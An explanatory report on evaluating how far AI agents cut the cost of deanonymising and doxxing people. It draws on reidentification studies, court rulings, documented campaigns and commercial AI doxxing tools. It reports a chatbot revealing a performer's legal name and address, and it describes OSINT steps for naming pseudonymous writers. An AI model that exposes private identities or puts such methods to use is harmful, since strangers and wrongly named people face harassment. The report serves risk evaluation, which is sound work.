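# Measuring how much AI agents lower the cost of deanonymising people

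## Why anonymity has depended on the cost of finding out

Deanonymisation means linking an unnamed or pseudonymous account, text or record to a real person. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, at first mostly as a risk in published datasets such as hospital records, film ratings and phone logs. People who write online under a pseudonym face the same risk. They mention their town, their trade and the age of their children, and a patient reader could often use these details to work out who they are. But paying someone to do that reading costs money, and hardly anyone was worth the expense. AI systems that search the web by themselves can now do much of the reading, so the protection this expense provided has to be measured again.

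### The vocabulary

A hypothetical nurse posts on a forum for hospital workers as "quietharbour" and criticises her employer. A reader who works out her real name has deanonymised the account. Another reader notices that someone on a running site complains about the same night shifts and the same bad knee, and wonders whether one person runs both accounts. Deciding whether two sets of traces belong to the same person is called identity resolution. It doesn't require a name, although most deanonymisation consists of several such decisions in a row.

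Doxxing is publishing someone's identity or private details without consent, usually to expose them to harassment. A colleague who learns who quietharbour is doxxes her only if they publish it, for example by posting her name and street in the thread. Doxxing can also happen without deanonymisation, as when somebody posts the home address of a local politician whose name everyone knows.

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigation that uses only sources open to the public or for sale. Tracing the nurse through her posts, town race results and a purchased address record counts as OSINT, but breaking into her email does not.

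In this field, an agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that plans and carries out many steps by itself, such as searching, reading pages and checking candidates. For example, someone gives it quietharbour's posts and asks who wrote them. The agent lists five candidates, rules out four whose ages don't fit and returns the remaining name, without a person choosing the steps in between.

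Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's result, time or cost compared with the best they could do without it. This baseline includes search engines and paid lookup services. Suppose a resentful ex-colleague needs six hours to find the nurse with those tools and forty minutes with an agent. The uplift is only the five hours and twenty minutes saved, because the ex-colleague would have found her anyway. If a lookup service would have returned her name in a minute, there is no uplift.

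Practical obscurity is the protection people have because public information about them takes too much work to find and combine. The nurse's race times, a staff newsletter with her photograph and her remarks about the knee had all been on open web pages for years, but nobody had combined them.

### Three tasks that look alike

News reports tend to use "deanonymisation" for at least three different jobs.

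| Task | The attacker starts with | The attacker wants | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an account | Posts by an unknown writer | The writer's name | Naming somebody else who fits the same description |
| Finding a hidden account | A name and a known biography | That person's pseudonymous account | Picking an account when the person has none |
| Compiling a dossier | A name | Address, relatives, relationships, habits | Mixing in the life of a namesake |

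Different kinds of deanonymisation also involve different attackers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) associate naming the person behind an account with doxxers, and finding a known person's hidden account with stalkers. They add that the difficulty of any matching problem depends on the number of candidates and the probability that a true match is among them.

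A tool's precision on one task can be very misleading about another where that likelihood is different. Suppose an employer wants to know which of 1,000 staff write on a forum for whistleblowers, and ten of them do. A tool finds the right account for eight of the ten, and wrongly links 2% of the other 990, about twenty people, to an account. Eight of its 28 accusations are right, a precision of 29%. Now suppose someone tests the tool on 1,000 people who all have accounts there. It gets 800 right, picks a wrong account for twenty and gives no answer for the rest. Its precision is now 98%, only because everyone in the test has an account. Lermen and colleagues make that favourable assumption in most of their matching experiments and vary it in a separate analysis. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't show how often an employer searching through all its staff would accuse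 the wrong person.

Naming the person behind an account can fail for a different reason. The writer may have left no public trace under their own name to match the posts against. The right answer is then abstention, which means giving no name because the evidence is too weak.

An attacker compiling a dossier already has the person's name, which is the best search key. An agent that assembles an accurate life history from a name has therefore not shown that it could get from a pseudonym to the name. Nor does naming a pseudonymous account show that an agent could compile a dossier, because the clues that identify a forum writer (shifts, hobbies, turns of phrase) come from different places than a home address or a list of relatives. Precision is the share of names that are right when an agent names accounts, but the share of statements that are right when it compiles a dossier, where even one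 wrong address among forty true statements can send somebody to a stranger's door.

The same distinction applies to protections. Writing carefully under a pseudonym helps protect against someone trying to identify the account's owner, but it doesn't help a person whose address is for sale.

### Attacks on tables

Research on deanonymisation grew up around the narrower problem of organisations removing names from tables of records, then publishing or selling the tables as anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that removing names did little to hide people's identities. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The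 figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

ZIP code, sex and date of birth can single someone out because there are more possible combinations than people. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The city had five ZIP codes, which, with two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays, gives 365,000 combinations. The list held 54,805 voters, so there were nearly seven combinations for every voter, and most voters had one to themselves. Hospital data often included the same three fields with a diagnosis, and the voter list included them with a name, so anyone could join the two. Her lab's page *How unique am I?* describes the earliest example, in which she identified the medical information of a former governor of Massachusetts.

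The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. More important for measuring attacks, an attacker still has to match a unique record to a name. Sweeney later tried the full attack on volunteers in a public genome project. About 579 of them had given all three fields, and Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that she named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as matches. The attack was therefore very precise, but it left well over half of the volunteers who had given all three fields unnamed.

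In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas at Austin dropped the assumption that only certain columns can identify people. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. They asked how much an attacker must know about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

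Their argument for why so little is enough runs as follows. Suppose each fact the attacker knows has at least a chance δ of exposing a wrong record. A given wrong record then survives m such facts with probability at most (1 − δ)^m, and among N records the chance that any wrong one survives is at most N(1 − δ)^m. To hold that chance below a small number ε, the attacker needs about

m = log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ))

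facts. The size of the database enters only through its logarithm. With δ at one half, doubling the number of people costs the attacker one more fact, and a database a thousand times larger costs about ten. Hiding in a crowd works badly when people's records differ this much.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm gave extra weight to obscure films and declared a match only if the best-scoring record beat the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. They tested linking records to actual people on a much smaller scale. They took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, a public film site where people often rate under their own names, and found strong matches for two. They could not confirm either match, and they called the result a proof of concept that did not show what share of users was at risk.

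The third well-known result came from location data. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset, as Lermen and colleagues recount. Later work supports the pattern more than the exact figure. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* reports that three points single out 93% of people in call records from one million people, compared with 98% in a sample of 100,000. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of people in data from Shenzhen.

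These results cover less of the three tasks than their reputation suggests. Sweeney started with a record and found a name, while the Netflix attack started with a person's public profile and found their hidden record. De Montjoye's figure measures how many people would stand out to an attacker who already knew where they had been, without identifying any of them by name.

### Why most pseudonymous accounts were left alone

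All of this was public knowledge by the early 2010s, but people went on posting under pseudonyms without much trouble. Lermen and colleagues say this was because the attacks needed either structured data that an algorithm could match or a great deal of work by skilled investigators, who reserved that work for valuable targets.

A table join needs the same columns in both tables. Quietharbour's forum history contains a complaint about a closed bridge, a joke about the canteen and a remark that her son starts school in September, but no column for "employer" or "town". A person who reads those posts thinks of a particular town, but the matching programs of 2008 could not interpret them. There was also no second table with names in it, since the matching facts were scattered across a newsletter, a race result and a relative's photographs.

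A human had to investigate each account individually, so the cost per account did not fall with volume. Suppose an investigator takes six hours per account at $50 an hour. One account costs $300 and ten thousand cost $3 million, whereas a program that joins two tables can process the ten-thousandth row for almost nothing. The work was never much of a barrier to someone with a free weekend and a grudge against one person. It stopped people who wanted to unmask everyone in a forum, and people who would spend an hour on a grudge but not a day.

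Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI agents have lowered the cost of identifying and investigating people. Lermen and colleagues ran agents that tried to name forum users at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents produced dossiers matching the work of professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

### Obscurity in the courts

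Well before AI made the issue urgent, judges had concluded that the effort needed to find information protects privacy. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* describes how court files were once legally open to anyone but stored in back rooms, so a person had to go to the courthouse and ask a clerk to fetch them.

The US Supreme Court gave the doctrine of practical obscurity its name in 1989. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record sheets of several brothers. The FBI released the sheets of the brothers who had died but withheld that of the only one still living. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, the Court sided with the FBI because the information, though available elsewhere, was still "practically obscure". The ruling limits what an agency must hand over, but it does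 not stop a private person from compiling the same sheet by visiting every courthouse.

In a later case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Every Justice held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, though they disagreed about why. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for weeks had taken a team of officers and several cars, so the police rarely did it.

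Alito put no figures on this, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) tried to in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They priced one FBI agent following a suspect on foot at $50 an hour and a covert team of five at $250. Gizmodo's *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* gave the extremes of their comparison as up to $275 an hour for a covert pursuit by car and as little as four cents for tracking a phone. Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a new technique violates people's expectation of privacy if it is ten times cheaper than the one before it.

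Two scholars have proposed treating lost privacy as a ratio of costs. Their proposal concerns the police rather than hostile strangers, but it is still the clearest precedent for this approach. Soltani (2014), in *The Cost of Surveillance*, called the ratio an objective metric, which is fair only if everyone agrees which costs to count. The two scholars' figures leave out equipment and the time spent reviewing results. Leaving out review time may not matter much for a GPS log, but when an agent returns a plausible name, checking it could be the most expensive part of the job.

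European law addressed the problem through search engines. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a forced property sale that named a man with social security debts, and the notices later went online. In 2009 he asked the newspaper to take them down. It declined, so he asked Google to remove the links from its results. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his favour on 13 May 2014, in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*. The Court observed that a search on a person's name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of that person's life. Under certain conditions, people can therefore have a result removed from searches on their name, even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. They need not show that the listing harmed them.

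The remedy restores some of the effort that the search engine removed. Anyone can still find the notice by opening the newspaper's archive or by searching for the property sale instead of the man. In 2014 the extra effort was a real obstacle, because few people would go to that trouble to look up a stranger's old debts. An agent may make these searches routinely, for cents.

How much such a drop matters depends on the attacker. A state agency could always pay for a week of an investigator's time, while somebody angry about a forum post might have given up after an evening. A protection that still adds a day's work for one attacker may add nothing for another. The question is therefore by what factor the cost of finding out has fallen, for which attackers, and against which protections.

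## Choosing attackers and targets from documented doxxing campaigns

Before estimating costs, an evaluator has to decide which attackers the test should imitate and which people those attackers would look for. Documented doxxing campaigns are the best evidence on both, but they are a biased sample because a campaign is usually recorded only when somebody publishes something. The record leaves out the stalker who finds an address and tells nobody, and the employer who quietly works out which nurse writes under the pseudonym quietharbour.

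### Doxxing before language models

*Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large count of doxxing files, the texts in which attackers post what they have gathered about someone. The researchers collected 1.74 million files from three sites popular with doxxers, over six weeks in the summer of 2016 and seven weeks the following winter. A classifier trained on known examples flagged 5,530 of them, about 0.3%. On labelled test files, 81% of those it flagged were real doxxing files, and it caught 89% of the real ones. The researchers then read 464 files by hand.

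Most victims were young and not famous. In the files that gave an age, the average was 21.7 and the youngest victim was ten. About 82% of victims were male. Nine in ten files included an address, 61% included a phone number and half included information about relatives. The researchers could place only 75 victims in a community: 53 gamers, 17 members of hacking forums and five celebrities. They could infer a motive in 132 files. In 68 of these, the doxxer claimed to be punishing the victim for wronging somebody else, for example by scamming them, and in 52 the doxxer wanted revenge for being wronged personally. Seven doxxers were showing off, and five had political aims such as unmasking members of the Ku Klux Klan.

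Few of these attackers needed much skill. Commercial services would compile a file on a victim for as little as $5, and most of the information came from cheap sources. An agent that finds a victim's address for $2 therefore saves the attacker only $3 compared with the cheapest of these services.

The harm was visible in changes to victims' Instagram accounts. In the summer sample, 17% of the accounts named in doxxing files became more private or closed, compared with 0.1% of randomly chosen accounts. Some of the random accounts were probably dormant, which exaggerates the contrast. Most victims who restricted or closed their accounts did so within a week.

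Snyder and colleagues could say much less about whether the doxxers had found the right people. They compared the locations of the postal and internet addresses in 36 files that gave both, and 32 matched to the same state or region. This suggests that both addresses belonged to one person, but it doesn't show that this person had written the posts that angered the doxxer. Checking that would have meant repeating the doxxers' work, which the researchers thought unethical.

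Personal quarrels still start many attacks. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of doxxing survivors in mainland China, describes attacks that followed breakups, workplace disputes and a remark about a celebrity's costume. Attackers who could get leaked or grey-market data exposed the most sensitive details, including ID numbers and family information. Others relied on having many people take part. One survivor described a gaming streamer who routinely set teenage followers on people. A lone attacker can also be far more dangerous than a typical opponent on an online forum. EPIC, a US privacy group, warns that violent individuals have used data-broker websites, which sell personal records, to locate public servants they wanted to harm or kill.

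### Organisations that keep lists

In August 2019, during protests against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, a website called HKLeaks began posting cards about Hong Kong protesters and journalists. A typical card had a photograph, a date of birth, a home address and phone numbers. According to Citizen Lab's *Beautiful Bauhinia* (2023), the site listed 57 people at the start of September and eventually about 2,800. Its operators ran it for 21 months across at least 25 web domains and 24 Telegram channels. They claimed to be local volunteers. Citizen Lab could not identify them, but judged an operation backed by the Chinese state the most likely explanation.

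Part of the evidence is that some of the data was not public. More than 120 staff of the newspaper *Apple Daily* appeared on the site, and about a third of them suspected that their photographs came from applications for mainland travel permits, which a state-owned agency handled. One reporter noticed that his photograph didn't show a scar he had had since 2009. The agency denied mishandling data. If the staff were right, the organisation's main advantage was access to government files, and a test that used only open sources would understate what it could do both with and without AI.

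*Anonymous site ramps up 'doxxing' campaign against HK activists* (Blundy and Chan, 2020) reported that the people on the list received menacing calls and abuse, and that the authorities had charged nobody over the site more than a year after it appeared. The South China Morning Post's *Doxxing has become a powerful weapon in the Hong Kong protests* describes a man in his twenties whose card also gave his parents' names and addresses. Citizen Lab investigated who ran the site but did not check how many of the 2,800 had protested.

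Both police officers and protesters were doxxed in Hong Kong. After police officers stopped displaying identification in June 2019, some protesters published officers' phone numbers, addresses and relatives. Police officers were the victims in 70% of the doxxing cases that reached the privacy commissioner between June and September. Citizen Lab says this share is probably misleading, because protesters had little reason to complain when the police would investigate. In the United States, the immigration agency ICE now pays an AI firm to keep its agents' identities hidden (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents*). Some people fear that ICE could use the same technology to find whistleblowers, so an organisation that defends against deanonymisation may also attempt it.

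In mid-2024 Hamas released dossiers on more than 2,000 Israeli Air Force officers, with names, addresses, family photographs and in some cases bank details. Kappler (2025), in *OSINT*, says the group combined social media profiles, satellite maps and leaked databases, and that Israel's security service traces such work back to 2007. Neo-Nazi groups have operated on a smaller scale. In *The Continuing Threat of Doxing as an Extremist Tactic*, the Counter Extremism Project infers from the detail in some of their posts that they buy data or hire someone to do the work. It also describes a doxxing forum that helped people carry out swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to the victim's home.

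### Crowds with an organiser

The campaign that followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025 depended instead on large numbers of people each doing a few minutes' work. According to Reuters' *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025), employers fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined more than 600 people over comments about Kirk, and the true number is probably higher. More than 350 of them worked in education. The first influencers mobilised about half an hour after President Trump announced the death. By the end of the night, one account, Libs of TikTok, had shared the professional details of 37 people, and within a week it had shared at least 134 names and profiles.

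Followers did most of the searching. They sent in screenshots, and the organisers chose which to publish, often with an employer's phone number. One influencer's request for submissions drew more than 2,700 replies in a day. If each reply took five minutes, the replies took 225 hours of unpaid work. A website created to list Charlie Kirk's critics claimed nearly 30,000 submissions but had published only a few dozen when RNZ (2025) reported on it. The site raised more than $30,000 in three days and then vanished, according to The Daily Beast. Axios' *Thousands flagged online for cheering Charlie Kirk's death* (2025) reported that the site's operators described themselves as experienced political operatives who lawfully collected public data. They never identified themselves.

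If the site's claim of 30,000 submissions is even roughly true, the campaign was limited by the time its organisers had to sort and check them. An agent could do much of that work, so it might change this kind of campaign more by processing tips than by finding people. A test that measures only the search for people would miss that effect.

Huo (2025), in *She posted about Charlie Kirk’s death. Within eight hours, she was fired*, describes a woman whose Facebook post reached an X account with over 500,000 followers. The account named her and her employer. Reuters spoke to a person who received a call every minute for a whole day, and at least two targets said the harassment was so bad that they planned to sell their homes.

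Many of these people seem to have written under their own names, so the crowd didn't need to deanonymise them. *Automated Detection of Doxing on Twitter* (2022) recounts the philosopher David Douglas's three types of doxxing: deanonymising someone, targeting them by revealing where to find them, and delegitimising them by revealing something that damages their standing. In the Kirk campaign, people mostly showed employers remarks that only a few friends would otherwise have seen. Testing only whether agents can name pseudonymous accounts would leave out one of the largest recent campaigns, so evaluators should also test whether agents can find a named person's workplace or home.

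### When the name is wrong

Reuters found at least five people whom the Kirk campaign blamed for other people's comments. We can't infer an error rate below 1% by comparing these five with the 600 people whom employers punished. Reuters could count only the mistakes that came to light, and employers are among the few parties in such a campaign who might check that they have the right person.

Crowds also tried to identify the gunman. According to PolitiFact, an X post with more than 992,000 views named a 77-year-old retired banker, who told reporters that he lived in Toronto and had been there at the time. Users also accused a woman who had nothing to do with the shooting. A man's profile had disappeared after he posted about Kirk's event, and she told The Advocate that people assumed her account was his new one. Users then put her photograph into collages beside the FBI's pictures of a person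 of interest. AFP's *People Misidentified As Charlie Kirk's Shooter Fear Retaliation* reports that several people sent her death threats.

Her case is an identity-resolution error, the kind an agent could make in exactly the same way. It would see one account vanish, find another with similar features and join them. Other errors came from different causes:

- Somebody attached a school employee's picture to another person's post about Kirk, and the school received hundreds of calls, as Mahoning Matters reported. A Walmart worker became a target after an account impersonated him, according to Fortune (2025).
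- People looking for one woman's employer harassed at least two small Philadelphia firms with similar names, in an episode that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes.
- The extremism researcher Cynthia Miller-Idriss told the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Minnesota doxxing campaign targets educators and journalists after Charlie Kirk killing* (2025) that harassment also reaches people through an old address, or falls on someone's child or another relative.

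The forged post is the hardest of these for an agent. The agent could read the screenshot correctly, match the photograph to the right woman and still accuse someone who didn't write the post. A test therefore needs cases where evidence is false as well as cases where it is missing.

Naming the wrong person should count as a worse failure than giving up. Giving up harms nobody, but a wrong name harms a stranger and may have no consequences for the attacker. The stranger is also less prepared than the real target. Quietharbour knows that she has criticised her employer and may have locked her accounts, whereas a nurse who belongs to the same running club and has the same bad knee has no reason to expect to be targeted.

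### What AI has contributed so far

The clearest evidence of ready-made AI doxxing tools comes from Open Measures, which tracks extremism online. Antipov (2026) summarised its findings in August in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* ("Doxxing at the push of a button, no experience needed"). Open Measures found discussions of at least three such tools, dating from October 2025 onwards, on a far-right imageboard, a forum for anonymous posts and pictures. The makers had connected existing language models to search services and databases of leaked records rather than training their own. In March 2026 a user offered what he called a fully autonomous doxxing agent, which would supposedly produce a complete dossier from one request.

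Open Measures also found finished reports on at least four private people, which is good evidence that users aimed these tools at real targets. The claim about full autonomy comes from the man promoting the tool, and the forum's users warned that the models invented details and mixed up different people. Antipov doesn't mention anyone checking the four reports or any attack that followed from them. The setting is still worrying, because *Big Trouble on Small Forums*, by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, links the same imageboard to the perpetrator of a school shooting in Nashville.

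Researchers at Moonshot, which monitors violent extremism, observed a similar market directly. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes a tool advertised on extremist Telegram channels as able to "dox in seconds". It had a respectable-looking website with several price tiers, and an earlier version of the site listed the administrator of a sextortion channel as a contact. The advertising confirms that sellers expect demand from extremists, but it is not evidence that the tool works or is better than the $5 services of 2016.

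Ordinary chatbots have exposed people too. CyberScoop reported that xAI's chatbot Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name had not been public before, and that other automated systems then copied it across the internet. EPIC lists chatbots that give out home addresses among the ways AI companies can contribute to doxxing, but this warning doesn't include a count of victims.

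Some of the strongest claims have the least evidence. Kappler writes that AI-powered face recognition, together with satellites and leaked data, lets extremists build dossiers "within minutes rather than weeks", but he gives no timings, and the sources he names for the Hamas dossiers involve no AI. Reuters does not attribute the Kirk campaign to AI either. There are documented cases of people using AI to compile dossiers on private individuals, and of companies and hobbyists selling or sharing tools for doing so. We still don't know how many victims there are, or how many of them would have been safe without AI.

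### Four attackers for a test

The cases suggest four attackers that a test should imitate. The ranges below are judgements based on the campaigns, and an evaluator should vary them to see whether the conclusions change.

| Attacker | Time available | Budget | Targets | Tolerance for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 1 to 10 hours | Up to $50 | One | Low if they know the target, high if it is a stranger |
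| Online crowd | Minutes each, hundreds of hours together | Nothing each; up to about $30,000 for organisers | Dozens to thousands | High |
| Skilled investigator | 10 to 40 hours per target | $500 to $2,000 per target | One to ten | Low |
| Funded organisation | Thousands of hours a year | $100,000 a year or more | Hundreds to thousands | Low for one valuable person, high for an intimidation list |

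The novice's budget covers either several purchases from a $5 service or a month's subscription to a chatbot. A novice who knows the target will often recognise a wrong answer, but one who is angry at a stranger has nothing to check it against.

The replies to a single influencer's post give a rough idea of how many hours a crowd spends, and the $30,000 that the Kirk site raised is an upper limit for its budget. Crowds tolerate errors because each participant risks almost nothing and the posts spread before anyone checks them. An agent's warning that a match is uncertain may therefore stop an investigator without slowing a crowd.

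The estimate of 10 to 40 hours for an investigator is based partly on a study by Paleka and colleagues, in which volunteers judged that an AI-generated dossier about them represented a median of 30 hours of human work. The volunteers were not investigators, so this is only a rough guide. At $50 an hour, the investigator's work would cost $500 to $2,000. Investigators have clients and reputations, and some could be sued over a false accusation, so they need an identification they can defend.

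HKLeaks sets the scale for the attacking organisation. It doxxed 2,800 people over 21 months, or about 133 a month. At ten hours each, that would take eight people working full time, though access to government files could have cut the hours considerably. Such an organisation may also pay a lot to find one person. The 803 Fund, chaired by a former Hong Kong leader, offered HK$50,000 (roughly US$6,400) for information on one activist's whereabouts. The fund needed to find the right man, whereas a list meant to frighten a whole movement still works if some of the names are wrong.

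An agent may blur the distinctions between these rows, for instance by letting one person with a grudge search for hundreds of people. Evidence from cybercrime is mixed. Anthropic (2026) reports that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that an attacker's skill still largely determines how much AI helps. Neither studied doxxing, which needs less technical knowledge than breaking into a network, so novices could gain more here. But identity resolution also takes skill, and a novice without it may accept the agent's first plausible name. Finding out requires testing the same agent with people at different skill levels.

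### People the test must include

The test should include teachers, nurses and other public employees because they were the main targets of the largest recent campaign. It should also include activists and journalists, as well as police officers, immigration agents and soldiers, whose enemies have different politics and often more money. Young adults who play games online should be included because they dominate the older records of doxxing victims. Those records also include children, whom an evaluator can represent only with invented people.

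Some groups leave unusual data traces. Performers may have kept their stage and legal names separate for years. People who have changed gender may have records under both a former and a present name, and an attacker may want to expose the link between them. *Beyond the binary* uses data from a harassment site to study hate and harassment directed at people who have gone through a gender transition. People who have left a violent partner may have removed their addresses and closed old accounts. People in these groups would learn very little about their own risk from an agent's average success rate across the whole population.

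The test also needs people who could be mistaken for the target, such as namesakes, relatives, former residents of the target's address and colleagues with similar biographies. Without them, an agent can't accuse the wrong person.

Volunteers from universities are convenient, but they are a poor stand-in for most of these groups. Academics and students often have staff pages, publication lists and conference biographies that tie their full names to their interests and career dates, and many publish code. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the agent inferred time zones from the logs programmers leave when they save code, and decoded a home address from a family's email domain. A kindergarten assistant is unlikely to have left either kind of trace, but she may have an address in a voter file or a sister who posts photographs of every birthday. Testing on academics could therefore overestimate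 or underestimate how easily an agent can identify people in these groups.

Requiring consent also skews the sample. Someone hiding from a former partner has good reason to refuse when a stranger asks to investigate them, and people who agree may be less worried about what will turn up. Universities also offer few volunteers over 60, few police officers and few people without a degree. An evaluator who can recruit only at universities should report the result as the cost of finding academics and students. Before drawing conclusions about teachers or people in hiding, they should recruit through unions, professional associations and victim-support groups.

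## Pricing an investigation step by step

Finding out who quietharbour is takes several kinds of work, and an agent doesn't speed them all up equally. It may cut the time needed to read four years of forum posts from hours to minutes, while confirming the resulting name still takes an afternoon. An evaluator should therefore time each step separately and then add up the times.

### Six kinds of work

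*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 74 studies, divides OSINT into collection, processing, enrichment, analysis, verification, reporting and dissemination. That division suits an agency with a constant flow of material. An investigation to name one person is easier to time in six steps: framing the question, collecting traces, proposing candidates, ruling them out, corroborating the one who remains and writing up.

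Framing means deciding what would count as an answer. Answering "who is quietharbour?" could require searching a whole country, whereas "is she one of the forty nurses on this ward?" requires a staff list and some comparison. The step takes minutes but needs judgement, because an investigator who mistakes her for a doctor will search the wrong list of names for the rest of the investigation. An agent can speed up framing by suggesting narrower questions, but only the attacker knows why they want the name.

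Collecting traces is the slowest step to do by hand. The investigator reads the account's history and notes each remark about place, work, family and dates. This takes more patience than training, although a local reader will recognise a bridge's nickname that an outsider would miss. Tired people miss details and treat old facts as current. For example, a son who "starts school in September" in an old post may be ten by now. An agent can also misread dates, but it replaces nearly all of the labour.

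Proposing candidates means getting from a description to names. The investigator has to know what kinds of records exist and which might mention a night-shift nurse who runs. The usual failure is leaving the right person off the list, and the remaining steps can then produce only a wrong name or none. An agent replaces most of this work when the records are on the open web, and it can consider many more people for little extra money. A longer list is more likely to include the nurse, but also a stranger who matches her description by coincidence.

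An investigator rules out candidates by looking for facts that don't fit, which takes a couple of hours of comparison. The investigator must also be willing to give up a favourite, because people tend to stop looking for objections once they like a candidate. One wrong age can also eliminate the right person. Lermen and colleagues automated this step and the two before it, using a language model to compare the best candidates and reject false matches. An agent can do the comparison, but if it misread a post while collecting traces, it may repeat the mistake when it judges the candidates.

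Corroborating needs the most skill. A candidate may survive every objection because there is little information about her, so the investigator looks for separate evidence that she wrote the posts. A race result and a club newsletter that copied it count as only one source. Palmieri and colleagues surveyed the research and found that only six studies concentrated on verification, compared with 14 on collection, and that only one OSINT system had a measured rate of invented statements (4%, in favourable conditions). In an experiment they describe, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake intelligence to be true about as often as the real thing. Many of the models in these studies are now old, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers neglected to measure than of what current agents get wrong. For now, it is safest to assume that an agent speeds up corroboration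 by fetching more sources, and that a person still has to decide whether to believe them. An evaluator who gives the checking to a second agent should include its fees in the cost and test it for errors too.

Writing up means setting out the evidence so that somebody else can follow it. A client may need a write-up, but a crowd usually won't bother to produce one. The main failure is a confident summary that leaves out the doubts. An agent writes the draft, and the person corrects it.

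The table divides an invented ten-hour investigation into these steps.

| Step | By hand | Person's time with an assistant | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | Choosing the question |
| Collecting traces | 4 hours | 10 minutes | Looking for gaps |
| Proposing candidates | 1.5 hours | 5 minutes | Adding people the agent couldn't find |
| Ruling them out | 2 hours | 15 minutes | Reading the agent's reasons |
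| Corroborating | 1.5 hours | 1 hour for each name | Deciding whether the evidence is enough |
| Writing up | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Correcting the draft |

Training takes time as well. *OSINT Clinic* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) describes six undergraduates who trained for three months before the first workshop on their difficulties. They were looking for security weaknesses in small businesses rather than identifying people. Generative AI streamlined their work, but they struggled to monitor its progress. If an agent lets a novice skip most of this training, measuring only the hours spent on each target will miss that saving.

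### Cost per correct identification

The total for all the targets, divided by the number the attacker gets right, gives the basic measure:

cost per correct identification = (hours × wage + service fees + model fees + checking) ÷ correct identifications

In an invented example, an attacker who values their time at $20 an hour tries to name the writers of 100 accounts. By hand, each account takes ten hours, so the job costs $20,000. The attacker names 20 writers correctly, at $1,000 each. With an assistant, each account takes one hour and $5 in fees, so the job costs $2,500. The attacker names 50 writers correctly, at $50 each. The assistant appears to make each correct identification 20 times cheaper.

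But the $50 leaves out checking the names, which the ten hours by hand included. Suppose the assistant offers a name for 60 of the 100 accounts and each name takes an hour to check. Checking them adds $1,200 and finds the ten wrong ones. The total rises to $3,700, or $74 per correct identification, and the saving falls from 20-fold to a little over 13-fold.

An attacker who skips the checking pays only $50, but ten wrongly named strangers bear the consequences. The evaluator should report $50, alongside the 83% precision, as the price for a crowd, and $74 as the price for an investigator who has to defend the result. The $74 assumes perfect checking and rises to $82 if the attacker wrongly rejects five of the correct names.

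Checking adds more to the cost when the result is harder to verify. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, allows a person 20 seconds at $50 an hour to inspect each picture, or about 28 cents. A person can spot a botched edit at a glance, but confirming that a particular nurse wrote a particular post takes longer, and the hour of checking in the example costs about 70 times as much.

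Failures have to count because the attacker pays for them. If the evaluator averaged only the successful cases, the example would give $200 by hand and $25 with the assistant before checking, an eightfold saving instead of 20-fold. For a fast tool that rarely works, the same mistake would overstate the saving. At $25 an attempt and a 1% success rate, each correct name costs $2,500. *SkillJuror* (2026), a study of how AI agents use written instructions, divides the resources spent on all attempts by the number of complete successes. Applied to identification, this method wouldn't count a shortlist that happens to contain the right woman as a success.

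Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the same kind of ratio for language models: the expected cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Two of their assumptions don't carry over to deanonymisation:

- They treat repeated attempts at a problem as independent, so a 50% success rate means two attempts on average. An agent that fails to name quietharbour because she left no public trace will fail again tomorrow. The 50% describes how many targets it can name, and running it twice on each won't name them all.
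- They assume that a qualified human expert is almost always right. If the evaluator made that assumption in the example, the cost by hand would be $200 instead of $1,000, and the saving would shrink to less than threefold.

### Which prices matter most

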